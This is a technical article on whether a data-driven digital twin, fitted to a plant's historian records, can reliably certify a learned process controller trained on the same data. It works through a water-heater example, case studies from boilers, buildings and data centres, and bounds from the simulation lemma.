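# Shared blind spots when a data-driven plant model is used to certify a data-trained controller

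## What is being certified, and with what?

Process control is the branch of engineering that holds an industrial plant, such as a refinery, a paper mill or a waterworks, at the temperatures, pressures and flows its owners want. Simple automatic controllers do most of this work, human operators do the rest, and the plant's computers store what both of them did. Engineers can train a new controller on those stored data by machine learning. They can also fit a simulated plant, commonly called a digital twin, to the same data, and try the new controller on the simulation before it moves a real valve. If the simulated run stays within the plant's limits, they have a reason to *certify* the controller: to accept it for use on the plant on the strength of stated evidence. (The word implies no legal certificate.)

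A plant's records cover the conditions in which people chose to run it. A twin and a controller built from the same records therefore lack the same data. This can create a *shared blind spot*, a set of conditions in which both can be wrong without the test revealing either error.

### The control loop and its record

The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, splits an industrial system into the process, which produces the output, and the controller, which keeps that output to specification. In the control loop that connects them, sensors measure the process, the controller compares the measurements with a target (the set point) and computes a command, and an actuator such as a valve carries out the command. The measured quantities are the plant's outputs, written y. The quantities the controller can alter are its inputs, or manipulated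 variables, written u. A disturbance, written d, is an undesired change that tends to push a controlled variable the wrong way (NIST glossary, *Disturbance*), such as a cold night that chills the feed water.

In a closed loop, the output affects the input. In an open loop, fixed settings determine the input, and in manual mode, a person does. Loops also nest, so that one loop's measurement determines another's set point.

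A feedback controller is, mathematically, just a function. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, write it as u = π(x, r) and also call it a policy: it maps the plant's current state x, and possibly a reference r such as a set point, to an input. The state is whatever one must know about the plant now to predict what it will do next, given the inputs and disturbances to come. The plant is a function too,

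$$x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t, d_t),$$

and nobody knows f exactly. Everything that follows turns on how well a twin approximates f, and where.

The *historian* is the database that records a plant's sensor readings, set points and valve positions over time. MITRE's *Data Historian* entry also lists events, alerts and alarms, and notes that site-level historians often feed a larger one for the whole plant. Some controller or operator chose each value of u in the historian. The rule they followed, written down or not, is the *operating policy*.

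### A steam-heated water stream

A small plant illustrates these definitions. In it, steam heats water flowing at 10 kg/s. The output y is the deviation of the outlet temperature from its set point, in kelvin. The input u is the deviation of the steam flow from its normal value, in units of 0.01 kg/s. The historian stores one sample a minute.

The existing controller applies u = −0.8y. It cuts the steam by 0.008 kg/s when the outlet is 1 K too warm and adds 0.016 kg/s when the outlet is 2 K too cold. The disturbance is a slow drift in the inlet temperature. Without it, the outlet would settle at its set point and the historian would record only zeros. A year of operation gives 525,600 rows, each containing a value of y and a value of u. Each row can be matched to the outlet temperature one minute later.

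### Learned controllers

A *learned controller* gets its rule for choosing actions from training on data or in a simulator. For the water heater, the rule could be as simple as u = −Ky with a trained K, or it could be a neural network that reacts gently to small deviations and sharply to large ones.

Much of the research uses reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm tries actions, receives a reward or penalty for each, and adjusts its policy to do better over the long run. Learning this way on a production plant would mean running partly trained agents there, which *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (2025) calls infeasible on grounds of both safety and cost. The two alternatives are to train in a simulated process or on data from the real one.

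The second route is *offline reinforcement learning*. The algorithm learns from a fixed set of transitions (state, action, cost, next state) and never interacts with the plant. *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) gives historical plant data and batch records as typical sources. The policy that generated the data may be unknown. *HOFLON* (Durkin, Stolte and Mercangöz, 2025) notes that it could be any combination of manual operation and supervisory control.

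Many of these methods learn a function Q(s, a), an estimate of the total future reward from taking action a in state s. Training moves Q(s, a) towards the target

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a'),$$

where r is the recorded reward, s' the recorded next state, and γ a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. The reward and the next state come from the record. The maximum does not, because it runs over every possible action a', including actions that no operator ever took in state s'. No data correct the estimates for those actions, and the maximum picks out whichever one errs most on the high side. Durkin and colleagues describe the result as gross overestimation, and a policy that exploits value which does not exist.

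Several remedies keep training close to the record. Implicit Q-learning never evaluates Q at an unrecorded action. Conservative Q-learning raises the estimated cost of unrecorded actions. HOFLON learns a compact model of where past data lie and penalises actions that depart from it. None of these adds the missing data, and none can restrict the controller entirely to past behaviour without making it pointless, because a learned controller that reproduced u = −0.8y exactly would be no improvement on the old one. Durkin and colleagues say they want to beat the best run in the log by recombining pieces of past behaviour.

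Training therefore does little to establish that a controller is safe. Schoellig and colleagues' comparison of methods lists no intrinsic guarantees for model-free reinforcement learning, which learns a policy without modelling the plant. Someone still has to test the controller, and the usual proposal is to do so in a digital twin.

### Three kinds of twin

The term "digital twin" has a strict sense and a loose one. The review *Digital twins in process engineering* (Peterson, Gosea and colleagues, 2025) traces it to a 2002 industry presentation by Michael Grieves, for whom a twin consisted of a physical object, a virtual one and a link that carries data between them. Peterson and colleagues require the link to run both ways, but note that many people use the term simply for a detailed model. The loose sense is the relevant one for certification, because an approval test needs only a simulated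 plant that predicts how the real one would respond.

Twins differ in how much they take from the historian.

A *mechanistic* twin starts from physical laws such as balances of mass and energy. For the water heater, an engineer would equate the heat the condensing steam gives up with the heat the water gains, and use the historian to set a few constants, such as a heat-transfer coefficient. Such models take expert labour to build, but *Navigating industry 4.0 and 5.0* (2024), a review of modelling in chemical engineering, rates them as needing little data and reliable as long as their assumptions hold.

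A *data-driven* twin takes both its constants and the form of its relationships from the record. One example is a neural network that receives the current y and u and returns the next y, and whose internal parameters have no physical meaning. Such a twin is attractive because building one requires no knowledge of heat transfer. Peterson and colleagues warn that these models often rely on sparse, noisy data and may miss important phenomena such as faulty operation.

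A *hybrid* twin combines the two. In the parallel form, a mechanistic model makes a prediction and a fitted model adds a correction, learned from the gap between past predictions and measurements. In the serial form, a fitted model estimates something that is hard to measure, such as fouling on a heat exchanger's tubes, and passes it to the physical equations. Hybrids are increasingly common, but *An Exemplar of a Digital Twin in Mechanical Engineering* (Datongnon, LeJeune et al., 2026) finds that their engineering is insufficiently documented.

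Durkin and colleagues designed HOFLON for plants that have long logs but no first-principles model or high-fidelity simulator. The owner of such a plant trains the controller on the logs and has only those same logs from which to build a twin to test it. From here on, "twin" without an adjective means a data-driven one.

### The approval workflow

In its plainest form the approval has five steps.

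1. **Fit the twin.** Engineers export rows from the historian and fit a function that predicts the next y from the current y and u. They usually keep some rows back from the fitting, the *held-out data*, and measure the prediction error on those.
2. **Train the controller.** They train it on the rows directly, or by trial and error inside the twin.
3. **Run the controller in the twin.** From a starting temperature the controller computes u, the twin predicts the next y, the controller computes the next u from that prediction, and so on. Such a simulated run is a *rollout*. One day of the water heater takes 1,440 steps. Apart from the starting value and any disturbances that the engineers feed in, no plant measurement enters.
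4. **Compare the results with limits.** The outlet might have to stay within 2 K of its set point, say, with the steam valve inside its working range.
5. **Approve the controller**, or go back to step 2.

Each part of this procedure is ordinary. Feldkamp, Giabbanelli and David (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Modeling & Simulation*, list training and evaluation of AI among the standard uses of simulation. But an engineer who goes back to step 2 and retrains the controller until it passes has made the twin part of the training, even if the training algorithm itself used only historian rows.

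One might hope to skip the twin and score the new controller on the historian alone. Statisticians have a method for this, off-policy evaluation, which in its basic form weights each recorded run by

$$\prod_{t} \frac{\pi(u_t \mid x_t)}{\pi_\beta(u_t \mid x_t)},$$

the probability of the recorded actions under the new policy π divided by their probability under the operating policy π_β. Bloor and colleagues explain why this seldom works in a plant. Most industrial controllers are deterministic, with one action for each state, so the weight drops to zero as soon as the new controller would have done something else. Suppose the learned controller for the water heater applies u = −1.6y. It agrees with the old one only when y is exactly zero, and every run in which the temperature moved gets a weight of zero. A twin does return an answer in those cases, which is the reason for wanting one.

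### The covered region

Whether the plant model's answer can be trusted depends on whether the query lies in the *covered region*, the set of combinations of plant state and control action that the data contain often enough to learn from. Schweidtmann, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Obey validity limits of data-driven models*, use the term "validity domain" for much the same thing. They argue that without strong assumptions about the learned function, a data-driven model can be valid only where training points are sufficiently dense.

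All the historian's rows lie on a single line, u = −0.8y, so a separate range for each variable overstates the region they cover. Suppose that over the year the outlet deviation y ran from −3 K to +3 K. The steam deviation u then ran from −2.4 to +2.4. Together these ranges define a rectangle that contains the point y = +3, u = +2.4, where the water is already too hot and the controller adds steam. The historian has no rows there or anywhere else off the line.

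Schweidtmann and colleagues found that most earlier work in their field nonetheless used such boxes. A box suits data from simulations, where one can sample every combination, but industrial process data usually do not fill one. A tighter description is the convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains all the points, which for the water heater is a segment of the line. But the hull can still include conditions with no data. If a plant makes two products at two different temperatures and never runs in between, the hull includes the temperatures in between. Schweidtmann and colleagues therefore treat staying inside the hull as necessary but not sufficient for a valid prediction.

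The phrase "often enough" does not give the region an exact edge. If an operator opened the steam valve by hand one afternoon, the data would include a few points off the line, but with sensor noise, a model may learn very little from them.

### What the twin and the controller may share

"Trained on the same data" covers several situations, and they do not all look alike from the outside.

| Shared | What can still differ | On the water heater |
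|---|---|---|
| The same network | Only the test conditions | The network that predicts y serves first as the training simulator and then as the test |
| The same rows | The type of model and the way of fitting it | A neural-network twin and a Q-learning controller both use last year's 525,600 rows |
| The same period | The individual rows | The twin uses the even days of one winter, the controller the odd days |
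| The same operating policy | The rows and the dates | The twin uses 2023 and the controller 2025, with u = −0.8y in force throughout |

Training and certification share the most when both use the same network. In model-based reinforcement learning, the algorithm learns by interacting with a fitted model of the plant. Bloor and colleagues describe one such approach, World Models, which trains the policy entirely inside the learned simulation. If engineers then run the approval test in that simulation, they are testing the controller on the same model it was optimised against, including that model's errors.

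Separate models fitted to the same rows avoid this, but they still have the same gaps and faulty sensor readings in their data. Fitting each model to different rows from the same period helps little with anything that stayed constant throughout, such as the season, the state of the equipment or a miscalibrated thermometer.

A shared operating policy is the easiest to overlook. An auditor who compared the water heater's 2023 and 2025 data sets would find no shared rows or dates and could fairly call them separate, even though both sets lie on the line u = −0.8y.

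The controller u = −1.6y now goes through the workflow. Whenever the simulated outlet leaves its set point, the controller applies a steam flow that never appears with that temperature in the historian's data, but the twin still returns a prediction. If the predicted temperatures stay within 2 K all day and the controller passes, what can an engineer conclude about the real stream of water?

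## Are learned controllers tested this way in practice?

At least in research, some learned controllers are tested in the same data-driven model they were trained in. For *LSTM-Reinforcement Learning Hybrid Approach for P80 Forecasting and Control in Grinding Circuits*, a paper for the World Mining Congress of June 2026, Gomez Paredes and Gomez Sucasaca fitted a neural network to plant records, trained a controller in that network, and reported the controller's success in the same network. Other groups went on to try their controllers on real equipment, for periods from an hour to several months.

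### Success inside the twin

A grinding circuit reduces ore to particles fine enough to release the metal in them. Its operators watch P80, the particle size that 80 percent of the product by weight falls below. The controller in this study had to keep P80 within 10 µm of a 160 µm target.

The researchers took one-second sensor readings, discarded those outside operating limits, averaged the rest over five minutes and split the averages by date into 70 percent for training, 15 for validation and 15 for testing. Their twin was an LSTM (long short-term memory network), a neural network for time series that carries information from one step to the next. It predicted P80 five and ten minutes ahead from the previous 30 minutes of data. They compared four versions by R², the share of the variation in P80 that the predictions account for.

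| Inputs to the network | R², 5 minutes ahead | R², 10 minutes ahead | Mean absolute error, 5 minutes ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating variables | 0.62 | 0.60 | 6.25 µm |
| Operating variables and quantities derived from them | 0.71 | 0.69 | 5.10 µm |
| Operating variables and past P80 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 2.08 µm |
| All of these | 0.95 | 0.90 | 2.13 µm |

The version with operating variables and past P80 was chosen as the twin because it needed fewer inputs than the full version and was about as accurate.

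The jump from 0.62 to 0.94 looks like a large gain in knowledge of the plant, but it may mostly reflect persistence, the tendency of a slow quantity to stay near its last value. Suppose the controls had no influence on P80 at all, and its deviation from average, p, simply drifted:

$$p_{t+1} = \rho\, p_t + \text{noise}.$$

The best forecast is then ρ times the current deviation. Its R² is ρ² one step ahead and ρ⁴ two steps ahead. With ρ = 0.97, that gives 0.94 and 0.89, and the LSTM scored 0.94 and 0.90. The LSTM could therefore have got these scores without learning anything about the controls, though it may have learned something. All four models in the comparison are LSTMs. Including a plain persistence forecast would have shown how much of the 0.94 persistence alone could account for.

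A controller needs predictions of how P80 would change under different control actions. On the water heater, a twin that always predicted no change in temperature would do well on a minute-by-minute test, even though the steam valve would have no effect in that twin.

The training method makes this more serious. The controller learned from historical transitions and from rollouts through the LSTM. Each rollout ran ten steps, or 50 minutes, but the reported accuracy covers only the first ten minutes. The algorithm then worked backwards through the network to calculate how a slight change in each action would change the predicted reward. The controller therefore learns from the twin's *sensitivity* to actions, ∂ŷ/∂u, where ŷ is the predicted P80. R² compares ŷ with the measured value and doesn't test this sensitivity. In the study, a numerical check confirmed that gradients pass from the reward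 through the LSTM to the controller, which shows that a sensitivity exists but not that it has the right size or even the right sign.

The claim of success rests on the return, the discounted sum of rewards over a rollout. The mean return rose from −32.83 at the first training iteration to +1.94 at the 300th. According to the paper, a positive return requires P80 to spend a meaningful fraction of the rollout inside the tolerance band. The paper also reports that the controller brought P80 from about 183 µm into the band. All of these results come from the same LSTM that was used to train the controller.

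Gomez Paredes and Gomez Sucasaca state that their approach has no explicit mechanism against out-of-distribution actions, meaning actions unlike those in the data. They call the result a first stage and leave deployment-ready control to more advanced agents. However, they write in the abstract that deploying the system "ensures P80 stability within prescribed ranges of tolerance", a stronger claim that no plant trial supports.

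An earlier building study used the same arrangement and then added a short trial. In *From Data To Control*, De Wit, Schomaker and Broekhuizen (2022) fitted a recurrent network, the Neural Twin, to sensor records from two sports halls, a set of changing rooms and an entrance hall. Its average error on test data was about 0.2 °C. They trained a controller in each twin, using historical starting conditions and weather, and then compared it, still in the twin, with the conventional controller that had been running when the data were recorded. Energy use fell by 15, 7, 5 and 47 percent. De Wit and colleagues consider the last figure optimistic because the old controller also had to manage carbon dioxide and the new one did not.

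They then let the learned controller run one of the sports halls, and the room reached its set point. They write that measuring the energy saving there would have taken weeks or months, which they did not have. The test therefore supports the claim that the controller can regulate temperature in a real room, but the estimated saving of 5 to 40 percent comes only from the twin.

Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse*, built a digital twin of a real data centre's cooling plant in EnergyPlus, a physics-based building simulator, and calibrated it on the site's historical data. The twin is largely mechanistic, but the workflow is similar to that used with data-driven models. They trained many controllers in the twin, discarded those that performed badly there, and used the twin again to pick the best of the rest. The selected controller used 4.09 percent less energy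 than a rule-based baseline and kept the air entering the servers between 18 and 27 °C throughout.

The paper presents these as case studies on a real-world cooling system, but the savings are simulated. After calibration, the twin's prediction of total cooling power was off by 1.86 percent on average, nearly half the size of the saving. An error that affected both simulated runs equally would cancel in the comparison, but the two runs operated under different conditions. The winning controller consistently ran the chilled water colder than the baseline did, which cut pumping power and raised chiller power. A second controller that did not adjust the chilled water saved 3.08 percent. The winner's extra percentage point depends on whether the twin correctly predicts the trade-off between pump and chiller power at those lower temperatures.

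Zhang and colleagues also want the twin to keep approving actions after deployment. In their framework, it simulates each proposed action before the plant receives it, and moves any action that breaks a limit to the nearest safe one. An expert can check the result. They support the scheme with a theorem from offline reinforcement learning. Write J for the expected discounted reward of a policy π, M* for the real plant and M̂ for a cautious version of the twin that penalises uncertain predictions. Leaving aside errors in the starting state,

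$$J(\pi, M^*) \ge J(\pi, \hat M) - \frac{2\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\alpha.$$

Here R_max is the largest reward in one step, and α is the largest error in the twin's predicted probabilities over all states and actions, on a scale from 0 to 1. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, the guarantee is empty once α passes about 0.005, because the subtracted term then exceeds the largest possible total reward. The guarantee is useful only if the twin is almost perfect everywhere, including in conditions where the plant has never run. The 1.86 percent figure is an average over recorded operation, so it does not limit how large α can be. According to the paper, trials across large real data centres remain necessary.

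### Trials on the plant

*DeepThermal* (Zhan, Xu and colleagues, 2021), presented at AAAI in 2022, describes the best-documented case of a learned controller going from a digital twin to heavy industry. The system recommends settings for coal-fired boilers. Modern power units of this kind already reach 90 to 94 percent combustion efficiency, so there is little room for improvement, but *DeepThermal* calculates that a gain of half a percent would save a 600 MW unit more than 4,000 tons of coal a year.

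The training data covered one to two years of operation at each plant and excluded older data because equipment changes and wears. More than 800 sensors and about 100 control variables were reduced to 100 to 170 state variables and 30 to 50 actions, which were sampled every 20 to 30 seconds to give one to two million records. The twin was a recurrent network that followed the order of the physical process, from pulverising the coal to burning it to making steam. The controller was trained on the same records and on transitions simulated by the twin, after filters removed or penalised unreliable simulated transitions.

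The twin beat all four baselines, which ranged from a classical time-series model to a standard LSTM. The table lists a root-mean-square error of 0.00065 for the twin and 0.00169 for the LSTM. But for four of the five models, the listed root-mean-square error is smaller than the mean absolute error, which is impossible for the same set of predictions. The root-mean-square column may contain mean squared errors instead, in which case the ranking would stand. Either way, the scores measure only how well the twin predicts recorded operation, not whether the boiler would burn coal more efficiently under the new policy.

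For that, Zhan and colleagues went to the plants. At the Nanning power station, operators adjusted the boiler according to the system's recommendations in trials of 1 to 1.5 hours. Efficiency rose by up to 0.52, 0.31 and 0.48 percent at loads of 270, 290 and 310 MW. Three further trials at Langfang in July 2020, one of them just over two hours long, gave maximum gains of 0.65, 0.56 and 0.51 percent at 200, 250 and 300 MW. (These are percentage points: in one trial efficiency went from 93.34 to 93.99 percent.)

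No simulator score provides this kind of evidence, because the furnace does not share the twin's errors. If the twin had learned the effect of an important air valve backwards, following its recommendations could well have lowered efficiency within the hour. Other measurements were consistent with the gains. In one Langfang trial, the unburnt carbon in the ash fell from 0.56 to 0.38 percent. In another, the exhaust gas was 9.8 °C cooler, so less heat was going up the chimney.

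The trials are short and compare the boiler only with its own state at the start. The gains are also *maximum* increases, so random variation inflates them. Even if average efficiency stayed constant, the highest of 60 independent readings would on average be about 2.3 standard deviations above the first. Successive boiler readings are not independent, which would shrink this bias, and the actual scatter may be small. Comparing averages over longer periods, with and without the system, would remove the bias. It would also help separate the effect of the recommendations from that of the operators, who were probably paying closer attention than usual during the trials.

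Longer trials can also give imprecise estimates. In *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025) ran a learned controller in an occupied house for a month. They estimated an energy saving of 20.9 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 2.6 to 38.3 percent. The uncertainty may differ for a boiler, but DeepThermal's gains were reported without a confidence interval.

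The operators also provided a safety check, since DeepThermal displayed its recommendations on a screen and they could have ignored any setting they saw was dangerous. The trials therefore tested the controller and operators together. Each trial ran at one load setting for an hour or two, which was too short to encounter many rare faults or unusual batches of coal. DeepThermal also does not report the twin's forecasts for those hours, which would have shown directly how well the twin matched the furnace under the new policy.

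According to the paper, the system ran in four Chinese power plants and passed acceptance checks by industry experts. A longer evaluation of the boilers does not seem to have been published. The first author has since turned to cooling, and *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of their method in a real data-centre testbed.

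Trials in buildings have run longer, and several went well. In *Physics-informed Modularized Neural Network for Advanced Building Control by Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Wang and Dong (2025) fitted a network with a heat-balance structure to records from a student office in Syracuse, trained a controller in it and then used the controller to run the office for three months. They report potential energy savings of 31.4 percent. Before deployment, they tested the network's accuracy and also varied the heating and cooling inputs to check whether the predicted temperature moved in the right direction. The grinding study did not test how its model responded to changes in the control inputs.

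Mulayim and colleagues list two earlier trials in a Swiss demonstration building with controllers that were also derived from fitted networks. One ran for five days and saved 27 percent of energy against a measured baseline. The other used a network with physical constraints, ran for 30 days and saved 26 to 32 percent. So a controller trained in a fitted twin can work on the real system, but its success doesn't show that the twin would have detected a bad controller. Studies rarely test this by taking a controller that fails in the twin and running it in a building.

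To judge how well a digital twin tests a controller, one would need the same controller's results in the twin and on the plant, compared against the same baseline. The published cases come close to this but don't quite provide it. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026), a review, describes work by Silvestri and colleagues, who trained a controller in a simplified thermal model calibrated on measurements from a real building. In simulation, it controlled temperature as well as an idealised controller that plans ahead with a model, but used 29 percent more energy. In the building, over a two-month cooling season, it controlled temperature 68 percent better than the best rule-based controller without using more energy. Because the two tests used different baselines, we can't tell from these results how well the simulation predicted the controller's performance in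 the building.

The choice of baseline can change the apparent result substantially. For what looks like the same trial, Jiang and colleagues list energy savings of 15 to 50 percent and a 25 percent improvement in comfort.

### How common is the practice?

Learned controllers for buildings have usually been tested only in simulation. De Wit and colleagues cite a survey by Wang and Hong of 77 reinforcement learning studies, in which 11 percent tested their controller in an actual building and 90 percent used data from simulation software such as EnergyPlus. Most of the tests therefore relied on physical models rather than on networks fitted to a building's own records. De Wit and colleagues knew of only one earlier study that had trained a controller in a learned model of a building.

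That survey dates from 2020, and fitted twins have become less unusual since. Jiang and colleagues list six trials in real buildings. Two of the controllers were trained in physics-informed networks and three in mechanistic simulators, while the list gives no training environment for the other one. Mechanistic simulators are still in use. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump and Underfloor Heating Control* (2026) describes a controller that was trained in EnergyPlus and run in a real home without retraining, though it reports that the sun's heat was hard to reproduce in the model.

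One reason to expect more data-driven twins is that building a detailed simulator for every building brings back the engineering work that learning was supposed to save, as Mulayim and colleagues point out. Industry has the same incentive. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (2026), which reports on a controller deployed at a research factory, names offline reinforcement learning as a next step in order to depend less on high-fidelity simulators.

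The process industries have no comparable count, only scattered examples. *Real-time Grinding Energy Consumption Forecast and Control with Machine Learning*, a thesis, describes a system trained on historical plant data that recommends water flows for a mill, with a "projected" power saving of up to 2 percent. Durkin and colleagues tested HOFLON's start-up controller for a polymer reactor in 100 simulated episodes, with the same operating envelope, starting conditions and measurement noise used to generate its training data. Such a test can show that the method works under familiar conditions but provides little evidence about others. Bloor and colleagues, by contrast, describe a controller for the flatness of rolled steel that learned from factory data without any simulator.

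Commercial products are harder to assess. appliedAI's *ProcessRLC Autonomous Control of Complex Systems* (2025) describes a controller that learns with the help of a neural network, which is trained to model the plant and regularly updated. The company reports a 60 percent lower control error but doesn't say whether it measured this on a real plant or on the neural network model.

These cases show that the practice exists, but not how often companies approve controllers this way. Researchers choose which results to publish, and companies have little reason to publish their approval tests, especially those that went wrong. When a paper reports only simulated results, its controller may have been tried on a real plant later without anyone writing up the trial, or it may never have been tried on one.

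## Why can the twin not reveal errors outside the shared data?

Plants that behave alike in the region covered by the historian data but differently elsewhere would all produce the same data. A twin fitted to that data gives the same verdict on a controller whichever of these plants is the real one. If the controller would work on some of them and fail on others, the verdict is wrong for some.

### Two water heaters

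In the two example heaters below, the outlet deviation one minute from now depends only on the current deviation y, the steam deviation u and a disturbance d from the inlet temperature.

| | Heater A | Heater B |
|---|---|---|
| Outlet deviation after one minute | 0.5y + 0.25u + d | 1.7y + 1.75u + d |
| With the old controller, u = −0.8y | 0.3y + d | 0.3y + d |
| With the learned controller, u = −1.6y | 0.1y + d | −1.1y + d |

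Holding heater A's steam 0.01 kg/s above normal eventually warms its outlet by 0.5 K, which is about right for a real heater with 10 kg/s of water. Heater B is strange because steam has seven times the effect and an uncorrected deviation grows by 70 percent a minute. Under the old controller these differences cancel, so given the same inlet temperatures, the two historians would contain the same values in all 525,600 rows.

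The two heaters behave differently under the learned controller. On heater A, a deviation of 0.1 K shrinks to 0.01 K within a minute. On heater B, the same deviation changes sign every minute and grows by 10 percent each time, passing the 2 K limit after about half an hour.

The general argument needs four premises:

1. Engineers compute the twin from the historian's rows and nothing else.
2. They compute the learned controller from the same rows, and the verdict from the twin and the controller.
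3. Two plants that differ outside the covered region could both have produced those rows.
4. The controller leaves the covered region and succeeds on only one of the two plants.

Both plants then get the same twin, the same controller and the same verdict, which is wrong for one of them. (This assumes that any random numbers used in the fitting are the same in both cases.) A larger network or ten more years of data from the same operating policy doesn't help. The verdict may still be right for the real plant, but a wrong verdict would have looked exactly the same.

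### Knowledge from elsewhere

An engineer would dismiss heater B at once, because a stream of water doesn't run away from its set point by itself. This reason is sound, but it comes from physics, so a twin that uses it no longer depends only on the rows. *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (2026) gives an example from stock ordering, where an analyst with a structural model of demand can identify responses at order quantities that the deployed policy never chooses.

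Every fitted model contains assumptions of this kind. In Schoellig and colleagues' comparison of methods, linear regression requires a linear structure, a neural network a choice of architecture, and a Gaussian process (a statistical model of an unknown function) a kernel, which sets how closely the function's values at different inputs are related. Off the recorded line, these assumptions largely determine what the twin predicts, and the rows can't confirm them there. Even a correct assumption may be too weak to identify the plant. Both heaters are linear, so an engineer who knows that the plant is linear still can't tell which one it is.

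Outside knowledge can therefore defeat the argument, but the approval is then only as good as that knowledge.

### Controllers that stay near the record

The argument also fails if the controller never leaves the covered region. HOFLON's penalty for departing from past data helps keep the controller there, but Durkin and colleagues made it a soft limit, so a large enough predicted reward can outweigh it.

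Letting a controller operate outside the recorded data can be useful. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020) point out in *MOPO*, a method for learning from fixed data with a fitted model, that recorded behaviour is usually not the best available and that the new task may differ from the old one. On the water heater, staying within the data would mean keeping the old controller. A historian that records the habits of several operators leaves more room for improvement within the data.

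Factors other than the controller also affect which conditions the plant reaches. A night colder than any on record would take the plant outside the shared data even under the old controller. Engineers also cannot use a simulated run to establish that the new controller will keep the plant within that data, because an error in the twin can keep the simulation in familiar conditions while the real plant drifts away from them.

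### Smoothness

Physical systems often respond gradually, so a twin that is right on the recorded line should be nearly right just beside it. The two heaters' next temperatures, for example, differ by 1.5(u + 0.8y), which is zero on the line and grows in proportion to the distance from it. Judging how far from the line to trust the twin therefore requires a numerical limit on how sharply the plant can respond. A maximum of 0.3 K per 0.01 kg/s of steam within one minute would rule out heater B. The historian's data can't provide this limit, because y and u always moved together.

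Theorists state smoothness as a Lipschitz condition, which means that a function may change between two points by at most a constant L times the distance between them. In *Algorithmic Framework for Model-based Deep Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantees*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2018) apply such a condition to the total future reward predicted from each state. They call it a strong assumption and note that not every real environment satisfies it. Yu and colleagues write that a similar condition is "generally impossible to verify" in their setting.

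Even a correct limit on smoothness does not rule out errors outside the shared data. Heater C, for example, behaves exactly like heater A until the steam flow is 0.024 kg/s above normal, the highest flow on record. Beyond that, its surface is too small to condense any more, so extra steam adds no heat. Heater C never responds more sharply to steam than heater A does, and its behaviour is physically plausible. In a cold spell with d = −1.7, the learned controller holds heater A's outlet 1.9 K below its set point, within the temperature limit. On heater C it calls for more steam than the heater can condense, and the outlet settles 2.2 K below the set point. In the same weather the old controller added only 0.019 kg/s of steam and let the outlet fall by 2.4 K, so no row of data from such a spell would show the ceiling.

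A separate assumption is that the plant changes smoothly over time. *A Relearning Approach to Reinforcement Learning for control of Smart Buildings* (Naug, Quiñones-Grueiro and Biswas, 2020) trains a controller inside a network fitted to a building's records, retrains both as the building changes, and explicitly assumes that these changes are slow. In the paper's tests, a controller without retraining lost much of its performance over time. A plant can therefore come to behave differently from its records even if the controller keeps to familiar temperatures and valve positions.

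### Fitted models that generalise

Fitted models sometimes predict well where data are sparse, so data-driven twins do not always fail outside their data. Yu and colleagues tested an existing algorithm that trains a controller in a fitted model, giving it only a fixed data set. It clearly beat a standard algorithm that uses no model on two tasks, one of which required behaviour that the data did not contain. Their own method, which also penalises uncertain predictions, did better still on most of their benchmarks.

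However, Yu and colleagues could find this out because their tasks came with an environment where they could run the finished controller. The training data would have been the same if the model had generalised badly, so the data alone could not have shown how well it generalised. A plant owner who has only the historian cannot run this test. Luo and colleagues write that extrapolating from one part of the state space to another "sometimes involves a leap of faith".

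### The simulation lemma

The two-plants argument shows that an error can go unnoticed but not how large it can be. For that there is the *simulation lemma*, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in 2002 in work on efficient exploration. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, state it as follows, for rewards between 0 and 1 per step:

$$|V(s) - \hat V(s)| \le \frac{\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_T}{2(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

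V(s) is the expected discounted reward of running a given controller on the plant from state s, and V̂(s) is the same quantity in the twin. γ is the discount factor, and ε_R is the largest error in the twin's rewards. ε_T is the largest error in the twin's next-state probabilities, summed over all next states, and lies between 0 and 2.

The squared term makes this bound very loose. It allows the twin to misplace a further share of the probability at every step, until the total exceeds 100 percent. Lobel and Parr correct this and, for equal rewards, obtain

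$$|V(s) - \hat V(s)| \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\epsilon_T/2)}.$$

With γ = 0.99, the largest possible total reward is 100. For ε_T = 0.04, the original lemma allows an error of 198, which exceeds that maximum and so sets no useful limit, while the new one allows 66. The new bound is the lowest possible without further assumptions, because Lobel and Parr construct two systems that reach it. In one, the plant stays forever in a state with a reward of 1 per step. In the other, it has probability ε_T/2 at each step of moving to a state that has no reward and that it can never leave. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) infers that improvement must come from training simulators differently rather than from tighter analysis.

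Like the guarantee for the data-centre twin, both bounds depend on the largest error anywhere, which can't be determined from the historian's data. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a later version with two terms, one for the bias of the fitted model and one for the divergence between the new controller and the policy that collected the data. Predicting more rows from the same operating policy tests the model only in operating conditions that arose under that policy, however far the new controller departs from it.

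An exact equation shows more clearly where the errors matter. Luo and colleagues prove it as their "telescoping lemma". If the twin and the plant have the same rewards,

$$J(\pi,\hat M) - J(\pi,M^*) = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\rho}\,[\,g(s,a)\,],$$

$$g(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\hat s'\sim \hat M(s,a)}[\hat V(\hat s')] - \mathbb{E}_{s'\sim M^*(s,a)}[\hat V(s')].$$

Here π is the controller, M̂ is the twin and M* is the plant. J is the controller's expected discounted reward from the usual starting conditions. 𝔼 is an average, and ρ is the share of time, with later steps discounted, that the controller spends *on the plant* in each state s taking each action a. The next state is ŝ′ in the twin and s′ on the plant. So g is the twin's one-step prediction error measured in value, which is how much higher V̂ scores the predicted next state than the real one.

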